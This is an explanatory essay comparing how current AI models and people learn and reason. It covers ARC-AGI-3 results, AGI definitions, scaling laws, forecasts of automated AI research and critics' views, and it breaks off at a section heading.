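# How current AI differs from human learning and reasoning, and how close it is to autonomous scientific research

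## Narrow systems, general-purpose models and human learning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that perform tasks that require thought from people, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each system performed only one such task. The leading systems of 2026 attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures but have failed to complete open-ended research projects, which have no fixed method and no automatic test of success.

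The same contrast appears on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) discusses the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, but scored low on a set of simple puzzle games that ordinary people can solve.

A program can check a formal proof line by line, but research involves more varied work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list what AI researchers do, includes more than sixty tasks in six categories, among them watching training runs for faults and keeping large computer clusters running. The tests that forecasters rely on leave out many of these tasks, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

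### Narrow systems

A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task. A chess engine, for example, takes in a board position and outputs a legal move. Its search procedure plays out a very large number of continuations, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. The engine then plays the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way.

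None of this carries over to another task. The program can represent only chess positions, so it cannot take a draughts board as input. If the rules of chess changed so that knights could no longer jump over other pieces, a club player would adjust within a game or two and keep most of what they know about pawns and king safety. The engine would keep making the illegal jumps until a programmer rewrote the code that lists legal moves, and it would overvalue its knights until someone retuned the evaluation function. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is far more useful to science but just as narrow. It predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot draft an experiment to test that prediction.

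Language models broke this pattern. A passage that Willison (2026) posted on his blog groups AlphaGo and AlphaFold with the earliest neural networks, because each served a particular purpose, and distinguishes language models from all of them.

### The making of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is one trained on broad data that can attempt many kinds of task. Regulators have needed criteria that are easier to measure. The European Commission's definition, reprinted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), covers any model that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

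Large language models are the main example of general-purpose models. Each is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training the network means changing these weights.

In pre-training, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. Giving that token a probability of 0.9 leads to a penalty of about 0.1, while giving it 0.01 leads to a penalty of about 4.6. An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the penalty and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict the text, including grammar and chemistry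 that nobody programmed in, and most of its breadth comes from this stage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes a well-known series of AI tests, dates the period in which the field relied mainly on enlarging pre-training to 2019–2024.

A pre-trained network continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, using the same prediction task on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Then people, or other models, compare two answers, and the network is updated to make the one they prefer more likely. Models are taking over some of the supervision. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in overseeing training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6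 Astra debuts* (2026).

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, whose results a program can score quickly, such as code that must pass tests or a formal proof. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out long reasoning before each answer. The checker scores every attempt, often as 1 or 0, and training raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts. Nobody needs to know the solution beforehand, as long as there is a way to check it. The model can also generate its own training tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model creates new tasks of a given type, solves them, has the solutions checked and then trains on the reasoning that worked, for millions of tasks if needed.

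The same paper gives two conditions for models trained like this to automate a field: the underlying model must already contain enough knowledge of the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on correctness. Mathematics and programming largely meet both conditions, but exact feedback is hard to get in much of research.

The weights change at every training stage described so far. The developer then freezes them and releases the model. In normal use they stay fixed, even when a user corrects a mistake. In-context learning is adaptation to information in the current session without any change to the weights, as when a model reads the rules of an invented card game and plays it. Continual learning is lasting improvement through experience after the original training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains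 why learning on the job would matter. A system that started out weak at a job could become good at it, and safety tests before release could miss dangerous abilities that it picked up afterwards.

The finished model can then work as an agent, which means it acts in repeated steps with tools. For example, it might run a piece of code, read the result and decide what to run next. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold (or the "harness" in some sources).

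A model's scaffold, the software around it, can greatly change its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on the puzzle games that had troubled Sol. Astra scored 62.7% in a minimal scaffold, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the same weights and reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% in a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and summarized long sessions. OpenAI found that the same two features tripled Sol's score and got it through all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. So part of Sol's weakness at simple games came from its scaffold. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, track moving patrols and check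 its predictions against what happened.

### How people learn

People have no separate training phase. They learn while they act, and the learning stays with them.

People need few examples to learn. In ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, each puzzle shows a handful of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule. The rule is new each time, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Fast learning does not depend on language either. Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) gave human participants a virtual version of a maze from an earlier study of mice. Both species quickly got better at collecting the reward and showed sudden insights into the maze's layout.

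People also work out for themselves what to aim at. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions or a stated objective, so players have to infer what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so players also have to remember what they learned and combine it in new ways. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and between them they beat every game, though not necessarily individually. The human baseline for each level is the median among those who finished it.

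Retention over days is harder to test. Epoch AI tested it with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a single playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, 15 people were each given up to ten playthroughs and 60 hours, though two dropped out early. Their scores started low, and the best players had mastered the game after five playthroughs, according to a summary by Epoch quoted in Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. The AI agents had only their notes and automatic summaries to carry specific lessons forward. Since Astra's release, leading models have nonetheless scored above the median participant on average. Low scores therefore no longer distinguish the models from people on this test, but the models still have to reread their lessons from a text file, while people remember them.

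Transfer is the ability to use what one has learned in one field in another. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that an average player can work out even wholly new game mechanics in under ten hours. But an adult player draws on decades of experience with objects, obstacles and other people's intentions, while a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. There is no agreed way to decide how much of this prior learning to count when comparing how fast people and models learn.

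### Definitions of general intelligence

Whether a broad model with fixed weights is generally intelligent depends on the definition. A survey from two decades ago, cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) came into use as the opposite of narrow AI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits it to Ben Goertzel around 2007, though an early definition by Mark Gubrud dates from 1997.

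The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned this into a practical dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that Astra might come to be seen as the point when it did. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, contrasted his claim with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, out of the launch materials.

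The Remote Labor Index, an outside test, gives a rough idea of the distance by measuring the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from a best score of 2.5% when the index came out. Those results do not include Astra, which would have to more than triple Fable 5's score to complete half of the projects. Remote freelance work is also only part of the economy, so the claim lacks support under the charter's definition.

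*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and counts a total of 100% as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, which includes remembering what a conversation the day before was about.

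Hendrycks and colleagues list no score for any 2026 model on their project site, but a model with full marks in the other nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%. Adding a scaffold that keeps notes would probably not raise that score, because they treat very long inputs and document search as workarounds that hide the missing ability. By this standard, Astra falls short of 100% as long as it cannot store new experience. They concede that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and they recommend reporting the whole profile rather than only the total.

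ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea goes back to a formal measure of intelligence by its co-founder François Chollet. In ARC Prize's games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models of March 2026 had scored below 1%. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals. The efficiency measure also counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between moves or the training that came before.

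Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by contrast, found that Astra met a definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Whether Astra counts as AGI thus depends on whether the criterion is paid work, a profile of mental abilities, speed of learning or a consultancy's own scale. Money is also at stake in the choice of definition. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

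The leading models are now better described as "uneven", or "jagged", the word many researchers use, than as "narrow". A single system can prove theorems, fill in tax forms and learn unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Yet the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model, down from 92% for Sol. This means that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of admitting that it did not know.

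The *ARC-AGI-3* paper objects even to the word "jagged". It argues that the models still depend on training for particular kinds of task, and that their strengths simply reflect where data and checkers are available. The paper predates Astra's scores, which weaken the objection but do not refute it, because dense training on similar games could also produce high scores.

Researchers draw three conclusions from this unevenness. Some expect the gap to close within a few years, as larger models, more reinforcement learning and AI's own contributions to research improve the weak areas. Others hold that current systems don't learn the way humans do, and that further training adds to their abilities but doesn't enable them to master something new from little experience and retain it. Still others expect AI to automate research slowly, because research consists of many different tasks and the ones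 that are hard to automate will slow the rest.

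## The view that the gap will close within a few years

People who expect the gap to close soon hold a weak form of this view, a strong form, or, in many cases, both. The weak form is that existing methods are enough, and that larger models and more reinforcement learning will bring AI to human level in nearly all mental work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the insights behind systems like GPT-4 and o3, an early reasoning model, "will take us very far". The strong form is that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves, which will make progress much faster.

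Neither form implies the other. Existing methods might be enough to close the gap but still take twenty years, because chip factories and power stations are slow to build. Existing methods might also fall short, but automated researchers might find the missing method next year. The case for both forms starts from the history of the field.

### General methods and cheap computation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers keep making the mistake of building expert knowledge into their programs. This seems like the obvious way to improve a program because the available computing power looks fixed over the few years a research project lasts. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, and Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that simple, general methods that can use the extra computation have repeatedly overtaken the hand-built ones.

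Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, researchers who tried to encode human understanding of the game lost out to the massive search that beat Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helped at first in each field but later held it back.

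Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of an interview he gave in February 2026, his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" holds that clever techniques matter less than a few ingredients, including computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. OpenAI drew the same lesson at about the same time. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, recalls in the essay *An Alien Mind* that larger runs kept improving results in several projects at once, including robotics and language. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned.

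This history is a good reason not to rely on hand-built knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect language models to succeed, because a method can be general and still be the wrong one. According to the interview summary, Sutton himself is among those who doubt that scaling leads to human-like learning, since the models need trillions of tokens and people need far fewer.

### Scaling laws

Sutton's lesson gives no figure for how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Scaling laws do. A widely used one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to several hundred training runs, is:

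L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average penalty per token in pre-training, the −log p described in the previous section. N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the lowest penalty any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra penalties from too small a network and too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later refits changed these values.

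For a network of 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, the penalty falls to about 1.81, which means the probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times the computation.

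Such a law lets a company estimate the result of a very expensive training run from much cheaper ones. But the law predicts only L, not which abilities a model with a penalty of 1.81 will have. Anyone who uses it to forecast research ability has to assume that the curve continues beyond the range of the original runs, that enough good data exists, and that a lower penalty brings research ability.

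The returns also diminish. Multiplying N or D by ten roughly halves the matching term, whatever its starting value, so each further gain is smaller and requires a larger increase in N or D. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by Dean Ball from early 2026, gives the rule of thumb that ten times the computation takes a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 99.9%.

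Optimists answer that AI companies also get more out of the same computing power every year. Better network designs, cleaner data and faster software have the same effect as buying more chips. The essay cites Amodei's estimate that these improvements give each leading company about a fourfold gain a year. Two years of such gains would equal a sixteenfold increase in computation without new hardware.

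### Reasoning and long tasks

Pre-training alone did not produce models that could work through a hard problem. Pachocki dates the turning point to mid-2023, when an OpenAI project called RLSlow gave the first results that convinced him reinforcement learning would scale. Models trained with reinforcement learning could reason at length, and later ones could work for hours as agents.

Amodei says that reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as pre-training. Scores on competition mathematics and code have risen log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about the same number of points. He told interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark cites the growth in time horizons, from tasks of about 30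 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

Reinforcement learning therefore gave developers a second way to use more computation to improve their models, just as critics were pointing to the limits of the first. It is still unclear how far the gains extend beyond tasks whose answers can be checked. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He says progress is also uneven because companies choose which abilities to train. OpenAI, for example, believes it could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to automating AI research.

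### Abilities that once seemed missing

Models can now do many things they could not do a few years ago. Clark collects examples from AI research. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real faults in software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. In a test at Anthropic, models have to speed up a small training program. The average speed-up grew from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times.

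AI progressed even faster in mathematics. Clark's best evidence in May included a project in which a Google model attempted about 700 open problems and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians involved considered interesting. Later in the year, Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture.

Holders of the weak form add that none of this took a new architecture, or basic network design. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses reports that complicate that claim. They describe Astra as a looped transformer, which sends data through some of the same layers several times to get more computation from the same weights. Pachocki replied that the longest chain of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would make the change modest, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* from the Chinese financial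 news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement on unfamiliar puzzle games came from scale and how much from design.

### AI that does AI research

Proponents of this view argue that AI systems will do AI research themselves and remove whatever obstacles remain. Clark accepts that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not have to. He compares most AI research to building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Clark therefore argues that an uncreative system could still improve its successors, though more slowly than a creative one.

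The Hyperdimensional essay describes an imaginary company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for efficiency gains within current methods while 200 explore new ones. Agents could multiply the number of experiments both groups run, even if people still supplied the ideas. How much that helps depends on how many discoveries are left to make. If human researchers have missed a great deal, having ten times as many researchers might raise the yearly gain tenfold, but if they have already found most of what is practical, it might raise the gain by only a fifth.

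The strong form needs something close to the favourable case and enough computing power to run the extra experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think at least some acceleration is plausible, but they warn that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could limit it. They add that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. When Clark wrote, AI still fell short even on some of the engineering. On PostTrainBench, where agents take a small pre-trained model and train it further, the best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, against 51% for versions made by human researchers.

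### How the holders differ

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, holds the strong form of this view most firmly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A SAR is an AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their forecast mainly because of an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how fast Anthropic is now progressing. The forecasters' own model had put the chance of the implied speed-up below 4%, so they concluded that the model was wrong. They had erred by expecting slower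 progress, which favours the strong form, but their forecast moved by a year or more largely because of one uncertain estimate, so it could move back.

Clark's forecast is more cautious. In May he estimated at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, but he did not expect it in 2026. Later in the year, he wrote in *Import AI 480* that it was quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge.

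His colleague Amodei thinks the acceleration has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that the full version, in which a system designs and develops its successor autonomously, had not yet arrived and was not inevitable.

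Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September of his "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The company's stated target is less sweeping than SAR. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated researcher, due by March 2028, that works under human supervision. It also cautions that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than the company's figures for code and experiments.

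None of them wants to get there as fast as possible. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on improving AI capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses this as hopelessly inadequate.

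These warnings make it harder to dismiss the forecasts as marketing, although a 14-day wait is a small burden on Anthropic. Both companies still benefit when investors believe progress is rapid, and Pachocki bases his expectation on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

### Whether the next barrier will fall

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the next barrier will fall because every past one did. A list of past barriers includes only those that fell and leaves out any that remain. For example, GPT-4 could not store new experience in its weights during normal use, and the leading models of late 2026 still cannot.

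The barriers that did fall also all involved checkable tasks: fixing software, reproducing a paper's results and speeding up a training program. Developers could therefore train models on similar tasks. Clark makes this point about kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on a chip. He also allows that mathematics and computer science may be exceptions. Success on checkable tasks is good evidence that models will succeed on similar ones, but poor evidence that they can choose good research questions, because a choice of question may take a year to judge.

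The history also supports the weak form less than it seems to. Models learned to reason at length because researchers found a way to train them to do it, not just because developers enlarged GPT-4. Pachocki regards such advances as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and observes that they tend to come to those with the most computing power, but researchers still had to make them. Researchers have kept finding solutions so far, but the next obstacle could still require a new idea and take a decade to overcome.

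Clark replies that his argument does not depend on any single benchmark. All of them have flaws, but he relies on so many having moved in the same direction. Pachocki answers more boldly that AI does not have to match every human ability, only to surpass enough of them to matter. That is a strong reply about AI's effects, but in making it he gives up the claim that the gap itself will close. It also does not show whether the abilities that have improved are enough for research.

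OpenAI's experience suggests that they were not yet enough in the summer of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over to agents.

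## The view that current systems lack a human way of learning

Some researchers accept that AI has advanced quickly but think the systems learn in the wrong way. They disagree about what would have to change, and some of their predictions proved wrong in 2026.

### Causal models and a head start

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguished pattern recognition from model-building. Pattern recognition is finding features that predict a label or a reward. In model-building, the learner works out what causes what, and can then explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They argued that human thought is mainly model-building, while the large neural networks of the time mainly recognized patterns.

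They also thought people start with an advantage. Infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing (intuitive physics), and they understand that other people have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). People build new concepts by recombining parts of old ones. Each task they learn also makes the next one easier (learning to learn).

Their main example was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of experience with the game, DQN, a game-playing network from DeepMind, scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions reached up to 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was still playing almost at random after two hours of practice. Two of the researchers who made this comparison watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched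 the professional within 20 minutes.

DQN could also pursue only one goal. Someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest score or beat a friend by a narrow margin. DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals, and even changing the colours of the objects would have ruined its play.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because DQN started from nothing while the human had years of relevant experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines should not either. They expected future neural networks to start with more structure, either built in or learned from related tasks, and did not claim that networks could never catch up.

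Current systems no longer have the particular weaknesses that Lake and colleagues described. A language model can take on a new goal stated in a sentence, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person. It started with a great deal of prior knowledge, as Lake and colleagues said a fast learner must, but much of that knowledge came from text. The program EfficientZero, which Dwarkesh Patel discusses in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, supports their emphasis on model-building. It would probably beat a human novice at a new Atari game if both had two hours to practise. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games using a model it has learned.

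### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet turned the concern about experience into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified notation:

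intelligence = average over tasks of [S × G / (P + E)]

S is the skill the system reaches, weighted by how much the task matters. The other terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P stands for priors, the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. E stands for experience, the share supplied by relevant new information during practice. G stands for generalization difficulty, the share still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that handled all the practice examples.

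Suppose one system gets 40% of a solution from priors and experience together, and its G is 0.6. It scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each unit of skill. A second system gets 80% from priors and experience, and its G is only 0.3 because its starting state already covered more. It scores 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, a quarter of the first system's score, even if it performs the task equally well.

Chollet illustrates G with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. The shortest description of past examples can therefore leave out what a learner needs for the next one.

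Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet proposed approximating it with unfamiliar tasks that require only the basic ideas about objects, agents, numbers and space that people seem to have from birth. He also said that AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, one speaker doubts that this kind of efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

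The idea led to a clear prediction that failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported "a clear divide" between people and AI in the number of actions they needed. After Astra's results, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected this divide to last, but found that a leading model usually needs about as few actions as a person once it understands how a game works. Chollet was an early reviewer of that statement.

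The formula itself is harder to refute. Counting moves measures part of E, while Astra's training on text, and perhaps on similar games, belongs in P. Chollet could therefore say that the model had large priors and its efficiency was still low. But nobody can measure P for such a model, so he could use that defence against any result.

### World models and experience

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, thinks text is the wrong material to start from. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts the result of an action. A system with such a model could compare the predicted results of several actions and carry out the best plan. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said systems should learn these models from sensory input such as video, and would also need lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a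 company based on this idea. Smith (2025) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched.

LeCun kept this view despite progress in early 2026. In April, he said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). At a conference that summer, he said the models were essentially useless on real signals, such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He also pointed to the lack of fully self-driving cars and household robots, and said machines could not yet do what a ten-year-old can.

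Both comments predate Astra. If LeCun meant that language models cannot form a model of an unfamiliar environment and plan with it, he was wrong. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the objects and rules of new games in its own compact notation and used it to plan sequences of moves. Those games are far simpler than a kitchen or a street, though, so the results do not settle his claim about real signals. That claim is also hard to test because he named no task or success rate. The lack of household robots is weak evidence against language models in particular, since by his own account no other method had produced one either.

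LeCun's systems could learn a lot by watching, but Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) puts more weight on acting. It predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. In his lecture slides, Sutton defines knowledge as the ability to predict experience. By that standard, a model that can predict what people write about ice does not yet know what would happen if it stepped on ice.

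Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected even to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They therefore consider it a big mistake to rely on synthetic, or computer-generated, training data. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, though Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

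He also said that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, but he gave no scale, so no test could confirm or refute that. The prediction about experience has partly come true, since models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. But they learned from human text first, and "mostly" doesn't specify how much of their ability has to come from experience.

Sutton also disagrees with other critics, such as Chollet, who recommended hard-coding basic knowledge of objects and agents into general systems. *The Bitter Lesson* warns against such shortcuts. Progress since 2019 supports Sutton on this point, since language models got most of their knowledge of objects and agents from training.

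### How much data a child and a model need

Patel uses simple arithmetic to argue that people learn from far less data than AI models do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. At that rate, a child reaches roughly 110 million by the age of ten. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. That is about 136,000 tokens for each word the child has heard or read. Since a word averages slightly more than one token, the model was trained on just over 100,000 times as much text as the child. Patel estimates that today's leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so their ratios could be several times higher.

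The ratio shows that the models reached their breadth with far more language than any person encounters. It does not mean that children learn 100,000 times better. Chollet's own rule is that efficiency can be compared fairly only between systems that reach the same level of skill on the same tasks, and a ten-year-old cannot draft a contract or write code in a dozen programming languages.

One common reply is that evolution did the pre-training for people, but evolution cannot have supplied anything like the facts in a training set. Patel puts the genome at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, which strengthens his point, since three billion genetic letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. Chollet likewise describes evolution as a very narrow channel that can pass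 on only what stays stable over long periods. Evolution could still have supplied a very good way of learning, because the instructions for that may be short. That would explain the gap, but current systems would still lack what evolution gave people.

Children also see, touch and move. Patel estimates that this sensory information amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Llama's 15 trillion tokens are only 150 times as many as 100 billion. He doubts that the extra sensory data explains human intelligence, since people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent. But someone who loses one sense still has the others and still acts on the world, so this shows only that no single sense is essential. Children can also choose what to look at next and test a guess by acting on it, so they may learn more from each hour than they would from an hour of passive data.

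A third reply is that bigger models learn more from the same data, and that the human brain is bigger still. It has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts current leading models at about 5 trillion weights. The scaling law in the previous section limits how much extra size could help. When a developer divides computation optimally between weights and data, the penalty from limited size, A/N^α, is β/α times the penalty from limited data, B/D^β. With the original values, that ratio is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82. An infinitely large network would remove the size penalty, so the data penalty could grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the model worse. That would allow the data to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

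A factor of ten is far smaller than 100,000, so larger networks alone will not close the gap. But this calculation applies only to models that follow this law, and models with a different design or training method could follow a different one.

The best reply is that the amount of training data may not matter once training is over. A company spreads the one-time cost of training over billions of sessions. Users notice how quickly the finished model picks up something new, which it can often do from a few examples. Patel accepts the point about cost but thinks later skills still take too much data. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

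In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if a human-like learner were close, training models separately to browse the web and use Excel would be pointless. But a company developing such a learner might still train models in these skills to earn money in the meantime.

### Learning on the job

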